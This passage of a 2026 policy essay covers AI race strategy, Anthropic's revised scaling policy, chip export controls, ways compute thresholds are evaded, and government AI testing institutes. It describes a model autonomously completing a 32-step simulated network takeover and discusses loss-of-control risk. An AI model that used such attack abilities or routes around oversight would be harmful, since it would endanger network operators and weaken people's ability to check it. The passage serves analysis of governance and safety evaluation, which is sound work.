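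Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expected the leading coalition to offer rivals a share of the benefits to reduce hostility. It is doubtful that China would accept such an offer from a coalition whose stated aim is military superiority. The Cairo Review prefers a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to build an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, potentially with China as a member. This proposal still depends on the United States having a lead.

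### Deterrence, a state project or a halt

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals wouldn't let any state gain a decisive lead in AI. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state close to superintelligence would threaten the survival of the others, so they would sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

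A rival probably wouldn't watch passively, and this is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. But threatening to strike a rival that gets too close is also dangerous. Nuclear deterrence relies on an attack that everyone can recognise. Here a state would have to guess how close its rival was to a breakthrough, and a breakthrough in software may be invisible from outside. A wrong guess could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

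Others want the state to run AI development itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all intellectual work. A single project would reduce the number of competing American teams, which generally lowers risk in the 2013 model. It might also protect model weights better, since RAND has found that companies may be unable to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services without government help. The drawback is that other countries would see the project as an American weapons programme.

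Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but asks what would make it less dangerous. Her proposals, based partly on interviews with specialists, include a technical board with legal power to refuse new training runs, and rules that let either junior staff or leaders call an emergency pause. The project would keep assessing how hard it is to control advanced AI, and would be free to give up the race if control looked too difficult. That freedom would be hard to preserve, because politicians who had spent tens of billions of dollars to beat China would be under great pressure to interpret ambiguous evidence favorably.

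Supporters of an international halt reject the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the earliest researchers to warn about loss of control, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no developer is careful enough, so it makes no difference who leads. Governments would have to agree to stop and check that others had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests research on chips with built-in controls for this purpose, but the methods still need development. The Cairo Review notes that China would have to take part and that Washington's insistence on dominance is an obstacle. *Core views on AI safety* says that if control proves nearly impossible, Anthropic should sound the alarm and perhaps direct its efforts towards halting progress, and that the company should act as though this might be the situation until it has good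 evidence otherwise.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that depends much more on what its competitors do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in two cases. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, every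 competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. The policy does not promise a delay if a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind.

This makes the argument for using a lead to be cautious into company policy, with the limits that the 2013 model would predict. Anthropic will use a lead to be more cautious while it has one, but it reserves the right to continue in a close race, which is the most dangerous situation in the model.

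Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a possible dilemma. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

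Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Its tests for biological danger had become ambiguous, because models passed most of the quick ones but this didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. Uncertain results made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". But Anthropic said it had put its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost, which suggests that precautions at that level don't require much of a lead.

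Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that some people now considered laboratories' safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Yudkowsky, quoted in the LessWrong copy of the post, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader there asked where he had called it empty in advance.

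Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day of the release, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. The earlier versions of the policy partly support him. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. But someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because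 of its promise to pause had good reason to think the promise was nearly unconditional.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some used only internally. Still, Anthropic largely judges its own progress, and a report that a risk is too high will cause much less alarm than a pause. Williams and Freund also argued that a company that believes only collective action can solve the problem should press harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

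In April Anthropic amended the policy to state that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made caution depend on competitors. Since April 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the head of Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

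## Computer chips as the point of control

Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States or a coalition of democracies would stay ahead in AI. Supporters of an international halt oppose racing, but they would also need to control chips, because governments would have to know where the hardware was to confirm that others had stopped training powerful AI.

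### Why chips are easier to control than software

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that chips are easier to govern for four reasons:

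- They are detectable. A cluster for training a frontier model holds tens of thousands of chips and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes.
- They are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- They are countable. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips can work out the most that they could compute.
- Very few companies make them.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI chips and had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in 2024. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access can't quickly build its own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market outside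 China for renting chips to AI developers.

Safety researchers want to control chips before training begins because regulators have little chance of finding every copy of a model once its weights leak. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and if the model can design a pathogen, one copy may be enough to cause serious harm. Sastry and colleagues concluded that governments would have to monitor the training of frontier models as well as their use, and that compute was the easiest input to monitor. Security officials also want to control chips because an adversary without them can't build the most powerful systems, however good its scientists are.

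Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI. It appeared sixteen months after the first broad American controls on AI chips, so it can't have inspired them. It acknowledged that governments were already targeting compute, mostly for geopolitical reasons. It also warned that denying chips to whole countries could raise tensions, encourage rivals to make their own and concentrate power. Finding a data centre in a satellite picture doesn't reveal whether its computers are training a chatbot or forecasting the weather.

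### How many chips reach the threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 can do. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose also that it achieves 40% of this on average. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so in that time one chip performs:

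10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 32,000 chips. Amazon's cloud division had announced a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would have taken nearly five months to reach the threshold. The order was meant to cover future models. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model that had crossed the threshold.

The reporting rule served a safety purpose by giving the government advance notice of such training runs. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23 operations, or about 32 of the same chips, because a small specialised model could still be dangerous. The order also told American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a very large training run. Researchers had earlier proposed such checks to close a gap in the export controls, which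 stopped a Chinese company from buying a chip but not from renting one. The order used the same measure of computation for safety and for denying technology to a rival.

### Better algorithms and longer thinking

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a system that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in three years. At the fastest, it would need about 540 after one year. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover a growing number of harmless models, and eventually the clusters would be too small to find.

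Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or trying many solutions and picking the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in run-time computation improves performance as much as a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8, well above the threshold. The 10^24-operation training run would take only about 320 of the chips in the example. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none imposed any duty based on run-time computation.

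Ord acknowledges that many methods stop helping beyond a certain point, and that extra computation works best when the answer is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. These limits do little to reduce the security concern, because an attack on a computer system is also easy to check. Regulators could try to count run-time computation too, but the duty would then depend on how people use a model, which nobody knows when its training ends.

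A developer can also start from somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. It quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

One reply, made in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so restricting chips may slow them down. This is true of some improvements, but the same paper estimates that developing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations. One chip from the example could do that in 28 hours. A better defence is that a threshold only has to be a first filter. Sastry and colleagues treated training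 compute as a rough proxy for danger and expected direct tests of models to replace it in part. If developers only have to file a report, catching a harmless model does little harm, though the rule may still miss a dangerous one.

Run-time computation affects export controls differently. If a model needs a lot of it, someone who steals the weights still has to obtain the chips to run them. The growing use of run-time computation, which makes training thresholds easier to evade, can therefore make chips more important to a country that wants to use AI on a large scale.

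### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI, along with much of the equipment and software for making them. The main stated purpose was to hold back China's military. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had stated a broader aim, saying that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Neither aim has much to do with preventing AI accidents, and the rules did not limit how many chips an American company could buy, even if it was careless about safety.

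The first rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower connections and almost the same processing power. On 17 October 2023 the department stopped relying on connection speed, which brought the H800 under the ban. Nvidia then produced the H20. It had much less processing power, which made it poor for training models, but very fast memory, which made it good for running them. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, told the government that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at running a trained model, and asked for controls on it.

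### What the controls did in China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the controls were pointless if DeepSeek had managed without American chips, and had failed if it had obtained banned ones.

A third explanation is that DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. The company said it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 of these chips, called H800s. On the assumptions above, the reported 2.8 million chip-hours come to roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold in Biden's order. So R1 is good evidence that a skilled team could get near the frontier with modest hardware, but weak evidence that chips didn't matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem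 had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. He may have been exaggerating, though he had no obvious reason to make an American policy look effective. A committee of the US House of Representatives also concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

Nobody has a good measure of how much, if at all, the controls have slowed Chinese developers. The narrowing gap in test scores that Abiri described suggests that the controls didn't stop China from catching up, but it doesn't show how fast China would have done so if it had unlimited chips. Phenomenal World reports that many new Chinese data centres stood partly idle in 2025. This casts some doubt on a general chip shortage, though China could have spare ordinary chips and still have too few of the best ones.

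Smuggling makes the effect even harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The middle estimate, 140,000, would be enough for four clusters of the size in the example. Phenomenal World put the black market at $1 billion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the controls, but IFP cites a single smuggled shipment worth almost twice the bureau's budget for enforcing export controls. Estimates of illegal trade are uncertain, but even the low one suggests that many chips got past the controls.

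### From rationing chips to exporting them

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced few limits, China and other adversaries remained cut off, and the countries in between could import only a limited number of chips unless the buyers passed strict checks. The rule also covered the weights of some powerful models. It was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Its security standards for big data centres would also have helped with safety by making weights harder to steal.

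The rule exempted small orders. IFP showed how a smuggler could exploit this by setting up 60 shell companies, each ordering up to 1,700 advanced chips, for a total of about 100,000. It proposed letting buyers in countries with a smuggling problem order the full amount only if the chips could report their location.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would burden American business and insult dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-class. In July, Trump released his AI Action Plan and ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data storage, models and applications, and the government helps sell them abroad with loans and diplomatic support. Officials call the package the "American AI stack".

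The program's stated aim is to keep other countries from depending on Chinese technology, so its purposes are commercial and strategic. Each package must include measures to secure the models, which is the closest the program comes to AI safety. Phenomenal World compares the program to the old empires' search for foreign markets, and argues that poorer countries will rent access to AI without learning to build it. It also likens the program to Biden's diffusion rule, since both divide the world into zones of American influence. But the diffusion rule treated a chip in a foreign data centre mainly as a risk, whereas the export program treats it as a sale and a source of influence.

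### The H20, the H200 and the government's share

The administration went back and forth on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it decided to allow them again. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% share for the government.

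The revenue share is hard to reconcile with the original purpose of the controls, because paying the US Treasury does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military. It makes more sense as a fee for permission to export, and critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said another reason to sell the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

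Huang makes a more careful version of that case. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) summarises his view that bans shield Chinese chipmakers from competition and force them to improve, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, a market Huang has valued at $50 billion. There is some support for his claim that bans push Chinese chipmakers to improve. By 2023 Huawei had a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, which increased fears that the controls were speeding up China's chipmaking efforts.

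The usual reply is that China was trying to replace American chips long before October 2022. Beijing's response to the sales supports this. After Lutnick's remark, Chinese officials told developers not to buy H20s, and in August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 products. Beijing is unlikely to let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips when it is already limiting their purchases. Amodei argued in January 2026 that sales would boost Chinese industry and that the United States shouldn't sell.

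Huang and Amodei may both be partly right, since a ban can leave Chinese developers short of compute for several years and also give Chinese chipmakers more customers. Which effect matters more depends on when AI becomes decisive. People who expect that within a few years, as Aschenbrenner did, will care most about the immediate shortage, while those who expect a competition lasting decades have more reason to worry about a stronger Chinese chip industry.

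The policy had moved far enough by 11 May 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba half as many, though the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. If its chips matched the one in the example, Tencent could have reached the 10^26 threshold in about three weeks. But none of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China.

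### The bills in Congress

In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill. A year later three stronger measures were close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to put them in the defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century.

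| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then extend American controls to their companies |

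The bills changed as they went through Congress. In January a committee approved the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. That version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. In November Lau and colleagues described a revised version with a permanent ban. The original MATCH Act would have stopped ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the current version would require the companies to get American permission.

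Some of this was already happening without new laws. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that in November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. Shortly before Scott gave his approval, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

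The sponsors mostly argued from national security. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that they cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying restricted chips to China. The Megaspeed controversy gave the bills much of their momentum, though it had no connection with whether AI systems are safe.

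The safety argument came from AI companies. Anthropic publicly supported all three bills. OpenAI's position was less clear. In October, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that OpenAI had stopped pushing for chip controls. Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the company had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter ones. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI may have changed its mind or lobbied more quietly for a while.

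OpenAI also argued publicly for a lead in chips, in a policy paper on building large computing sites. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, summarises the company's argument that this lead would let American developers pace frontier AI responsibly and give the United States and its allies more time to improve safety standards and oversight. This applies the earlier argument about keeping a lead to chips. The three bills limit what China can buy, but they don't require any American developer to slow down. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may also become easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to buy, so both companies could gain from the bills even if nobody used the extra time for safety.

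## Government testing institutes: from safety to security

A government can work out who is able to train a frontier model by counting chips, but someone has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Sastry and colleagues expected such tests to partly replace compute thresholds, and Britain and the United States had already announced testing bodies in November 2023. Both began as AI safety institutes, but neither has "safety" in its name today.

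### How an institute tests a model

A developer first agrees to give the institute access to its models, and the institute agrees to protect the company's secrets. Before a model is released, testers check it for worrying abilities, for example by asking it to break into a mock computer network. They report the results to officials or ministers and to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before customers find them. The public may get a summary or nothing, partly because a detailed account of a successful attack would help attackers.

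In May 2026 the American body, CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to its statement, carried by EIN Presswire as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. If a commercial model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, testers learn only that the refusal worked on that occasion. With the safeguards off, they can find out how much dangerous information the model can provide, and so how much harm could follow if a thief stole the weights or a user got around the refusals. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that deals with AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

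Companies have reasons to cooperate with the institutes. A government can check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against classified information that no AI company has, and a developer can tell customers and legislators that officials have examined its model. But neither institute can compel access to a model, delay a release or fine a company. A company can ignore the findings and, if it dislikes them, withhold its next model from testing.

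Open-weight models are an exception, because testers can download them like anyone else. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China's DeepSeek, according to a news list from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. But such a test usually comes too late to influence the release.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

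The British institute built a simulated company network to test whether a model could carry out a whole cyberattack without help. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that a newer version had done so in six of ten.

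A modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a long attack that usually fails into one that usually works. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of success at each, and a single failure ends the attempt. To finish three times in ten, the model must succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, because 0.963^32 is roughly 0.3. To finish six times in ten, it needs about 98.4%. Reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles the number of completed attacks. These percentages are illustrations rather than measurements, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again.

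Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, so the May result by itself is weak evidence of improvement. The April result is more informative because one complete run proves that the model can do it. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so neither result shows that Mythos Preview could take over a well-guarded bank. The results are more concerning for organizations that don't monitor their networks, as may be the case at a small hospital.

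### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain's institute grew out of the £100 million taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired. The government made it permanent at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States announced its own institute the same week. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an international network of institutes, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. NIST lists a joint British and American test of a model before its release.

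France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes an event dominated by economic opportunity, with investment pledges in the hundreds of billions. Vice President Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restrictions on AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The American safety institute did not take part, according to *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (Axios, 2025).

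The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons, to sign the closing statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. Vance opposed regulation, especially Europe's, while the British government complained that the statement didn't adequately address national security and wasn't clear enough on global governance. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about dangerous AI. Days later it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

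India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, with people, planet and progress as its themes. The change in focus suited many of the governments attending. A country without a frontier developer has little say over how a company in California trains its models, but it can gain a lot from cheap access to them.

Trump's return to office only partly explains the move towards growth, because France, as Kraus points out, had changed its position earlier. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had an AI company to protect, Mistral, which had raised €105 million that June. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister under President Macron, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill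 Mistral".

The EU kept rules for these models in the Act, which it passed in 2024. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and 3,200 of the chips in the earlier example would reach it in about 90 days. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by demanding access to a model and by fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the British institute's requests, the Commission's demands for access are legally binding. But the companies still run most of the tests themselves, so the Commission needs staff who can judge whether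 those tests are thorough.

### What the institutes kept and what they dropped

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the American institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios had reported on 29 May that it would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. In the announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but it gave the centre a mandate built largely around national security.

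| Subject | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept | Not among the risks Lutnick named |
| Bias | Dropped | Not among the risks Lutnick named, though a NIST consortium still has a group on it |
| Misinformation | Dropped as a focus | Not a priority; the White House wanted it out of NIST's risk guidance |
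| Crime, such as fraud and child abuse images | Became a priority | Not a named priority |
| AI systems from rival countries | No special task | Added |
| Foreign regulation of American companies | No task | Added |

The British institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. When it changed its name in 2025, it announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. It continued to work on loss of control, the risk that had worried Bostrom most, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend.

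The American changes went further. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* summarises Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" makes it hard to justify work on loss of control, which researchers had mostly warned about as a danger of future systems. Lutnick also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is a job for trade negotiators, and it means that the body testing American models also advocates for them abroad.

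Some of the contrast with the Biden years is exaggerated. The TRAINS Taskforce dates from November 2024, so the institute was already organising its tests around national security before Trump took office. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which had grown to about 280 members, but bias is still among the subjects of its six new working groups, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

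### Washington returns to testing

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The White House had shown little public interest in this work until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. An AI that could break into banks was a problem for the Treasury as well as the Pentagon, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had consulted banks about a new executive order.

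Officials disagreed about how far to go. Some publicly compared the system they wanted to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). An early draft would have made government review compulsory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The draft that reached Trump in May made review voluntary and gave the government 90 days of access to a model.

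Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony that day. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports that he disliked parts of it and didn't want to weaken America's position against China. By the time he signed it on 2 June, the 90 days had been cut to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change and a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation. Trump used the rivalry with China as a reason to delay a safety check, whereas Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead over China so that American developers could use part of it to be cautious.

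### What the order of 2 June does

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is about defending computer systems. It directs agencies to strengthen their networks within 30 days and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of vital services can coordinate how they find software flaws and release fixes, and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

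Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to create a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
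- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems early.

The section ends by barring the use of its provisions to require licensing or approval of new models. It never mentions CAISI, and the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, is only one of several bodies the lead agencies must consult. Yet CAISI had far more experience testing frontier models with their developers' cooperation than the order's text suggests.

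Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all welcomed the order, which imposed no obligations on them. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, worried that the choice of trusted partners could allow "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models under a different law, so companies deciding whether to cooperate with the voluntary framework also had to consider the government's other powers.

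### A secret framework and a weaker institute

The administration finished the framework in early August, around the 60-day deadline, but an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, because developers could train a model on published ones and its score would then mean little. That doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks NIST to publish. The paper also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. A mistake could let a dangerous model through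 if the threshold is too high, or waste the testers' time on harmless ones if it is too low.

CAISI meanwhile lost much of its independence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a year of upheaval. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been running the centre. The centre stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In the autumn it got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

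The White House has also become more involved in the centre's work. In the spring Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, one of them the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three of the centre's senior staff would move there. A White House official justified the move by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Supporters hope the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass technology companies, and outsiders can't check whether this happens because there are no published evaluations.

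Cairncross, who had carried out the June order, lost his job in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that he had clashed with colleagues and industry figures over how to increase oversight of AI companies without burdening them.

### Whether security saved the institutes or narrowed them

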